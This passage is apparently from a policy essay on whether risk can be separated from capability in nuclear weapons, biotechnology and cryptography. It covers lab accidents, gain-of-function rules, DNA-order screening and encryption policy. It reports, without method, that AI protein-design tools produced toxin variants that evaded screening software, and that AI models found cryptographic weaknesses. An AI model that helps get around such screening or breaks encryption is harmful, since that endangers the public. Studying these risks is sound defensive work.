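A state needs both the ability and the desire to build a bomb. Removing either is enough to prevent one, so it makes little sense to credit either cause with a fixed share of the result. The causes also support each other, since a government that can see its neighbor's plutonium under seal has less reason to want its own bomb. Demand for nuclear weapons may now be rising. DW reports that researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for defense, and that policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia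 invaded Ukraine in 2022. If such countries came to doubt their allies, material controls would have to restrain capable states that wanted the bomb, which is much harder than what the controls had to do for most of the past 60 years.

### The arsenals that already exist

Keeping the number of nuclear states low limits how many governments could start a nuclear war, but it does not make the worst possible war any smaller. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian, with more than 2,000 on high alert. The total is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

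These arsenals are not limited by a shortage of material. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* puts the plutonium in weapons or available for them at about 140 tonnes. That is 17,500 significant quantities, which is more than the number of warheads in the world. There are also some 1,100 tonnes of HEU. Pledges to put surplus material beyond military use can be reversed. Russia promised not to use 25 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons program for military purposes, but it may have renounced that promise in a law it enacted in October 2025.

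Most of the tail risk from nuclear technology therefore lies outside the safeguards system. The nuclear powers' arsenals also make that system harder to improve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to work toward disarmament, and many non-aligned states refuse to accept stricter inspections until the nuclear powers honor that commitment.

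## Biotechnology: containing pathogens and screening DNA orders

A nuclear bomb needs a material that few states can make and that inspectors can weigh. Pathogens are harder to control because they reproduce. Someone could grow any quantity from one stolen vial, and inventory records would not reveal the theft. Protection therefore depends on several weaker measures: laboratory containment, limits on research, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and defenses that work once a disease is spreading.

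### The record of attacks and escapes

A state carried out the deadliest known biological attacks. The Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Small groups have done far less harm. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but the anthrax its members sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and caused no known illness.

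Accidents have killed more people than these groups did. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified at least 66 deaths and found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention before the accident, but the convention has no inspectors to check compliance.

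Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. Other escaped pathogens could spread between people. A flu strain that had vanished in the 1950s returned almost unchanged in 1977, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and by one estimate it killed about 700,000 people. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. Some people suspect a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If it did come from a laboratory, that accident did more harm than all the others combined. The total harm from laboratory accidents is therefore uncertain by millions of deaths, and counting small accidents better would not narrow the range.

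There have probably been more attacks than are known, because an attack can look like a natural outbreak. Health officials in Oregon first blamed the outbreak there on restaurant workers' hygiene. They recognized it as an attack about a year later, after Rajneesh accused his own followers.

Even a complete count would be weak evidence of the trend. Since about 2000, the price of a synthetic gene has fallen roughly a hundredfold, from several dollars per letter of DNA to less than ten cents. If the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack had risen tenfold over 25 of those years, from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of seeing no such attack would still be about 91 percent. If the yearly chance had stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be about 98 percent.

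The record is better evidence about what stopped people in the past. Aum's failure suggests that in the 1990s money and determination could not replace practical skill. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that this barrier is falling as cheaper synthesis, laboratory automation and help from AI models make it possible to do what once took a state program.

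### Containment and its accident rates

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the pathogen. At level 3, air flows inward and leaves through filters, and staff handle live samples inside ventilated cabinets. Level 4 adds airlocks, decontamination showers, and usually full-body suits with their own air supply. The barriers are layered so that if one fails, another can still contain the pathogen.

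The best figures on how often barriers fail come from the United States, where laboratories must report any loss or possible release of the most closely regulated pathogens. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss, and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel et al., 2012) lists 727 reports from 2004 to 2010, of which eleven involved an infection. Roughly 10,000 people were authorized to handle these pathogens, so the rate was about 1.6 infections a year per 10,000 authorized people.

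This is reassuring about the average accident but much less so about the worst one. Most of the eleven infections were with the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia, which rarely spread between people. A flu or SARS virus might escape just as rarely but do far more damage. In 2004, two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS at work, and the virus spread to seven other people, one of whom died, before health officials contained it.

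Data on laboratory infections are poor outside the United States. A worldwide review by Blacksell and colleagues (2024) found published reports of 309 infections between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year. At the American rate, a workforce of about 90,000 would have that many. Far more people handle infectious samples, so most cases presumably go unpublished. Many countries do not require laboratories to report infections, and a laboratory that does so voluntarily risks its reputation. Hardly anyone records how many hours people spend on work that could infect them, so it is impossible to tell whether the accident rate is rising or falling.

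Researchers at King's College London found 51 biosafety level 4 laboratories operating in 2023 and another 18 planned or under construction. If all of those open and the accident rate per laboratory stays the same, accidents at this level will rise by about a third.

### The dispute over making pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what might evolve in nature and to prepare vaccines. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams announced they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the result showed which changes to look for in wild viruses. Critics thought few practical benefits justified making a virus that could cause a pandemic.

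The two sides disagree enormously about the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such flu work in one level 3 laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, answered that an escape from his laboratory should occur less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of the critics' range, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as frequent. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accidents in ordinary laboratories, whereas Fouchier multiplied in the effect of each extra safeguard in his own. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because carelessness or poor training can defeat several safeguards at once, although his laboratory may well have been much safer than average.

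American policy has moved from case-by-case review to prohibition. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for new rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued instructions within two days and again in June, as listed in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

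The permanent policy (United States Government, 2026), dated July 20, 2026, covers every pathogen instead of a fixed list. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape immunity, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The ban extends to "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Projects that merely might produce one of the seven outcomes need a recommendation from a new independent review body. The government can still fund purely computational work, and an interagency group is to look at privately funded research later.

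Researchers must declare in writing whether their project falls under the rules. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls outside them, so someone who files a false one has at least a 75 percent chance of escaping an audit that year. But the penalty is loss of current funding and up to five years without new federal money for the life sciences. It can also apply to scientists who unexpectedly produce a forbidden result and fail to recognize it.

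The combination of heavy penalties and broad wording worries even people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch told 虎嗅网 that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease altogether. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training.

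A definition based on risk covers new research that a fixed list would miss, but researchers have to guess whether it applies to their work, which a list would make clear. The agencies' detailed guidance, due by mid-November 2026, therefore matters more than usual. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

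The ban lowers the world's risk if the experiments stop altogether. If they instead move to a private company or to a country with weaker containment, pathogens may leak more easily than before.

### How a company screens a DNA order

Scientists who need a gene usually order it online from a company that builds DNA to any specified sequence. In 2002 a team in New York used DNA ordered this way to make infectious poliovirus without a natural sample. Private firms responded by developing screening software for voluntary use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

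The company first confirms who is ordering, which institution they belong to, and whether that institution plausibly does this kind of work. Software then compares the ordered sequence with sequences from listed pathogens and toxins and flags any close match. A biologist examines each flagged order. Dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with benign relatives, so the biologist has to judge whether the flagged sequence is dangerous, and may ask the customer what it is for. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

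The human review is necessary because malicious orders are rare. Suppose that companies receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and that the software wrongly flags one harmless order in 100. Reviewers then face about 10,000 false alarms for one real threat. If each takes 15 minutes, that is 2,500 hours of skilled work. More sensitive software would miss fewer threats but flag more harmless orders, which would raise the cost of review.

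The system also relies on dangerous sequences resembling those on the list. AI tools that redesign proteins make this less reliable, because they can design a protein with the same shape as a known toxin, and perhaps the same function, but a rather different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The weakest program flagged only 23 percent of the sequences.

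The team warned the software's makers and worked with them on updates before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws. After the updates, the programs flagged an average of 72 percent of all the variants and 97 percent of those that seemed most likely to work. These averages are not directly comparable with the 23 percent, which came from a single program. For safety, the researchers made none of the proteins and used computer predictions to judge which were likely to work. Some of the missed variants may therefore not work, and a few that were predicted to fail may work.

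The repair was quick by the standards of security policy, and it reached companies through software they already used. But it addressed the design tools of the time, and better tools may require another repair. Google DeepMind has built a trial system that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as an aid to screening. Watermarks could speed up approval of legitimate designs, but they will not catch people who use a tool without them. The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* recommends a more general remedy, which is to judge a sequence by its predicted function as well as its resemblance to known threats.

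### Which screening rules are binding

Even good screening software can catch only the dangerous orders that suppliers run through it. At the end of 2026, no rule in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

| | Instrument | Status at the end of 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy, November 2026 | Adopted, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
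| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Voluntary | Nobody |
| European Union | European Biotech Act | Proposed | Nobody yet |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The 2025 executive order had required a replacement within 90 days, but the new policy was issued 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a system verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the systems with mock attacks. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized.

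In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Gronvall notes in the same article that the rules exempt machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. The largest gap is that private laboratories and companies that take no federal money may buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve only these customers save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the effect abroad, since foreign suppliers that want access to American buyers may adopt the American rules without a treaty.

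Congress could close the domestic gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all suppliers that sell to US customers to screen orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Besides the civic reason, the DNA makers also have a commercial one, since companies that screen currently compete with companies that skip the expense, and a law would bind both.

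British ministers were considering a law in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, and EU health ministers first debated it the following June. The proposal lists sensitive sequences that sellers would have to control and trace. An EU advisory committee, the EESC (2026), wants rules like those for the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, including licenses for end users who receive the most worrying products.

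### Defenses that work after a release

Prevention may fail, and outbreaks also occur naturally. The harm then depends largely on how quickly the disease spreads compared with how quickly people respond. Suppose 100 people are infected, each infects 2.5 others, and each round of infection takes five days. Infections then double every 3.8 days. The table compares this with slower spread, ignoring the immunity that people gain by recovering. An international campaign aims to have a vaccine against a new disease ready in 100 days. For Covid-19, the first vaccination outside a trial came about 330 days after the virus's genome was published.

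| People infected by each case | Doubling time | New infections per round after 100 days | After 330 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.8 days | More than the world's population | More than the world's population |
| 1.25 | 15.5 days | About 8,700 | About 250 million |
| 0.9 | Shrinking | 12 | Fewer than one |

In the first row, the disease spreads through the population before even the faster vaccine is ready. Real epidemics slow down sooner, because people become immune or stay at home, but the comparison shows why other defenses are needed to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready. If those defenses halve transmission, a vaccine that takes 100 days arrives while the outbreak is still small, but one that takes 330 days does not.

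Surveillance can detect an outbreak before hospitals notice anything unusual. Laboratories can test sewage, or samples from travelers, for unfamiliar genetic material. At the fast rate of spread, finding an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gives officials a head start of about 25 days, which they lose if they wait that long to act.

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can be running before anyone knows there is an outbreak. They also require no information about the pathogen, so they would work against an unknown virus as well as a familiar one. To stop a disease in which each case infects 2.5 others, transmission has to fall by more than 60 percent. Cleaner indoor air would probably not achieve that by itself, because people also infect each other at close range, but it can still be useful, as the second row of the table shows. The obstacle is cost, because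 every building needs the equipment and the only visible benefit for most of its life is fewer colds.

Vaccines take longer to arrive but are far more powerful. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster partly because of DNA synthesis, the same technology that worries security experts. Designers worked from a genome that Chinese scientists had posted online and ordered the DNA they needed without waiting for a sample of the virus.

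Good defenses might also discourage attacks. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that a RAND study of August 2026 counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, alongside controls on materials and information. Preparedness could plausibly deter a government that wants a military result and expects to be identified. An attacker who wants only to cause fear may be harder to deter. But the same defenses work against natural and accidental outbreaks, so they can be worth their cost even if they deter nobody.

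### Whether risk has separated from capability

Absolute decoupling in biotechnology would mean that expected deaths from attacks and accidents fall even as DNA gets cheaper and more people can use it. Nobody has demonstrated that, or even relative decoupling. The price of DNA is easy to track, but there have been too few attacks, and the record of accidents is too incomplete, to estimate how expected deaths have changed.

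The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's proposed targets for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent of suppliers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 percent of suppliers screened and 90 percent of those caught dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of being caught. That would reduce the risk from such orders by a factor of about 3.6.

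A 3.6-fold reduction in risk is modest compared with a hundredfold fall in the price of DNA. It would keep residual risk from rising only if the elasticity of inherent risk with respect to the cheapness of DNA were below ln(3.6) / ln(100), or about 0.28. If every supplier screened and caught 97 percent of dangerous orders, the limit would rise to about 0.76. The actual elasticity is unknown. It may be low, since the price of materials was not Aum's main difficulty, but it may rise if other barriers, such as the skill required, weaken.

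The calculation is too favorable if attackers can tell which suppliers do not screen, because they will order from those suppliers rather than choose at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure where an order might get through. In another respect the calculation is too harsh, since a caught order can lead the police to the buyer, while a buyer who obtains a cheap gene still has much more to do to make a weapon.

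## Cryptography: restricting a protective technology

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It is mainly a defense, unlike a pathogen or bomb material. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks and, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), cars and city power grids. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a computer check that a payment or software update came from the sender it names. But encryption also hides drug traffickers' messages and collections of child abuse images from the police.

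Weakening encryption for everyone helps the police catch some criminals, but it also helps other criminals and foreign spies steal data. Limits on encryption therefore reduce total risk only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

### Why faster computers favor the defender

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who can do no better than try them all. The table assumes a machine that tests a trillion keys a second. On average, it would find the key after testing half of the possible values.

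| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

A longer encryption key adds little work for the user. AES, the most common cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Doubling the key length therefore requires about 40 percent more computing from the user, while it multiplies the attacker's work by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

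If everyone's computers become a million times faster, adding 20 bits to the key restores the attacker's original search time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Encrypting a message still takes far less time than before, because the user's computer is faster too. In the missile example, by contrast, the ship had to add interceptors faster than the attacker added missiles.

Users gain only if they switch to longer keys. DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The government adopted AES three years later.

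The advantage is smaller for public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key. Its security depends on hard mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers in the case of RSA. A newer family of methods uses elliptic curves. Mathematicians know shortcuts for factoring, so a 3,072-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 128-bit AES key. Doubling the length of an RSA key also means the user needs roughly eight times as much computation for its slowest step.

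A large quantum computer would remove even that advantage. If an attacker used one to run the algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, doubling the length of an RSA key would multiply the attacker's work by only about eight, which is much the same as the increase in the user's work. Nobody has built such a computer, but no proof rules out a comparably fast algorithm for ordinary computers.

### Export limits on key length

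During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition. Officials feared that the spread of strong encryption abroad would stop the National Security Agency (NSA) from reading the foreign communications it intercepted. From 1992 they readily approved exports of mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners.

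Even students could soon break 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in a public contest in three and a half hours.

Foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption could also get it elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. The government relaxed the export rules in 1996 and dropped most limits on retail products in January 2000. The limits may still have helped the NSA for some years, because most people use whatever encryption their software comes with. How much useful intelligence this produced is secret, so outsiders cannot compare the benefit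 with the harm the limits did.

Some of the harm came much later. Software makers had kept support for the weak export settings so that new programs could communicate with old ones, and many never removed it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which could expose connections to servers that still accepted the 512-bit RSA keys used for export. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, including the NSA's website. Breaking one of these keys had taken a large team several months in 1999. By 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

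Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, a similar weakness in another method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains. The researchers showed that both weaknesses could be exploited, but not that criminals had exploited them. Still, a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security had left Americans exposed 15 years after the government dropped it.

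### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that ordinary businesses could afford, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with 80-bit keys but let the police decrypt them. Each chip would have its own master key, split between two federal agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. Each call would carry a block of data from which anyone with both halves could recover that call's key. Police with a court order could request both halves, but a corrupt agency could not decrypt calls on its own.

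In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while making the data block useless to the police. In a *Time*/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan once they had heard what it was. The chip was voluntary, few people outside the government bought one, and the plan had failed by 1996.

Clipper's failure shows how hard it is to make a voluntary escrow scheme work, because a criminal who knows which telephones have a police key will buy one that doesn't. It does not show that escrow is insecure, because too few people used the chip to test whether the agencies could keep its keys safe.

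### The argument over access for the police

The dispute resumed in 2014, when Apple and Google announced phones that even the companies could not unlock. James Comey, then head of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark". Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

Abelson and colleagues argued that guaranteed police access would reverse some of the best practices in security. Modern messaging systems delete each key after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old conversations, but police access requires somebody to keep a copy of the key or the message. This access also makes systems more complicated, which creates more places for flaws, and engineers would struggle to test the new features because police use them in secret. Whoever stores the access keys becomes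 an attractive target. Abelson and colleagues also asked which governments would get access, since a company that opens its phones for one country will find it hard to refuse others.

A hypothetical example shows why the stored keys matter. Suppose a database holds keys to a billion phones and police use it 10,000 times a year. If thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of copying the whole database, the expected loss is 10 million phones a year, or 1,000 for every lawful use. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is one phone for every lawful use. A theft would be unlikely in any given year under either figure, so years without one would do little to show which figure is right.

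Outsiders have broken into police access systems before. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems for handling court-ordered wiretaps. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, then advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The comparison is imperfect because these systems gave access to calls rather than to a store of encryption keys, but the break-ins support the warning that such a store would attract attackers.

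William Barr, then US attorney general, gave the best-known reply in a 2019 speech. He said that no product is perfectly secure, so an access system should be judged by how much it adds to existing risk. If a phone already stops 99 percent of threats, he argued, reaching 99.5 percent may not justify the harm to public safety. But going from 99.5 to 99 percent doubles the number of threats that get through, which could do a great deal of harm across a billion phones.

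Barr's other argument is stronger. Companies already guard secret keys for signing software updates, and he knew of no case where a theft of those keys had defeated encryption. This suggests that a company can protect a very valuable key. But only a few employees use update keys, and only occasionally, whereas an access system might have to answer thousands of requests a year from many police forces. Each request would be another chance for error or fraud. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether a frequently used key can stay safe, and neither has data from a system of that size.

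### What investigators have lost, and what they have found instead

Data on blocked investigations are poor, but US court reports on wiretaps give a long series. In 2014 investigators encountered encryption in 25 of 3,554 authorized wiretaps and failed to read the messages in four. In 2019 they failed in about 440 of roughly 3,200, or 14 percent. The true number of blocked investigations is probably higher, because police have little reason to request a wiretap on a service whose messages they know they cannot read.

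Other figures were too high. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in 2017. In May 2018 it admitted it had counted some devices more than once, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Child abuse investigators may have lost the most, because they often rely on companies to find illegal images. Meta began encrypting Messenger end to end by default in December 2023. Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, fell from 36.2 million that year to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from companies combining related reports, but the center still counted about 7 million fewer incidents. Some of these would have been duplicates or old images, but others could have led the police to a child in danger, and nobody can tell how many.

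Police have other ways to get evidence. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case six weeks later, after an outside company had opened the phone. The research group Upturn found in 2020 that at least 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones.

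European police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. By 2023 that operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran a similar network, Anom, and more than 800 people had been arrested by the time it ended the operation in 2021. Ordinary company records also help investigators. Carter and Daskal (2018), in *Low-Hanging Fruit*, surveyed American law enforcement officials, who ranked identifying the company that held the relevant data as their biggest difficulty with digital evidence.

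Breaking into one phone or network leaves other people's encryption intact, so it is usually better than weakening everyone's. But it is expensive, it cannot replace automatic searches for abuse images, and it depends on software flaws that the police have a reason to keep secret.

Governments still ask for general access to encrypted data. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. This left law-abiding customers with weaker protection, while anyone with something to hide could store files with another service. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new order limited to British users.

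### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Limits and access systems are deliberate ways to weaken encryption. Mathematical advances can also weaken it, and AI has made these advances more frequent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described researchers using an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improve an attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

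In a statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government before the statement was posted.

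On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography now in use but said they did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the discovery new and valid. He told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

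Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they have not said whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. They also have not disclosed the methods, the exact dates of discovery, what an attack would cost, or whether it would need a quantum computer.

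Outsiders have tried to infer the missing details, but their accounts are unconfirmed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several common methods but suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), infers from clues like these that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he trusts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too.

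Secrecy gives defenders time, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green about the July findings, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it. Experts often need to study subtler improvements, even those with a computer-checked proof. To judge the December findings, the public has to rely on the companies and on agencies that saw the details.

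The NSA has told AI companies to halt AI-assisted research on encryption while it considers tighter rules, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that these could include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI object that laboratories in other countries would carry on, but they are adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping people develop new attacks.

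Limits on commercial users seem easier to justify than a general halt. A publicly available model that finds attacks helps anyone who wants to break encryption, whereas defenders can use controlled research, such as the work that led to the December warning, to learn what to replace.

### Whether the replacement can arrive in time

The companies' findings came when a replacement was already available. NIST had asked for quantum-resistant designs in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2016, there would have been no agreed standard to move to. Green made a similar point in July (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that with the transition under way, AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, provided it does not undermine all of the hard problems on which cryptography relies.

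The time available is an adaptation buffer, the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it widely. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether this buffer is long enough. Some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years needed to move to new encryption, exceeds the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption.

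Suppose that medical records must stay secret for ten years, migrating to new encryption takes four years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption eight years from now. A record sent just before the migration ends needs protection until year 14 but becomes readable in year eight. Even an instant migration would not protect a record that a spy copied when it was sent last year, which would become readable a year too early. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

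Earlier replacements were slow. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, but the main browsers only stopped accepting website certificates that relied on it in 2017. That was just about in time, since researchers first publicly demonstrated a practical attack that same year.

The official timetable for the present transition was similarly long. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan. It would disallow the old public-key methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Five weeks later, NIST (2026) promised a faster schedule. Anthropic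 and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Progress is uneven. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic and that people with up-to-date devices get it automatically. But a few large services carry much of that traffic, so the share of systems that have switched may be far lower. Digital signatures are further behind than encryption, and some equipment cannot receive new software. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. That rule keeps new purchases from adding to the problem but does not replace old equipment.

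Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000 software repairs, could cause outages in important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, but an agency that both breaks codes and protects them has a reason to delay warning others about weaknesses.

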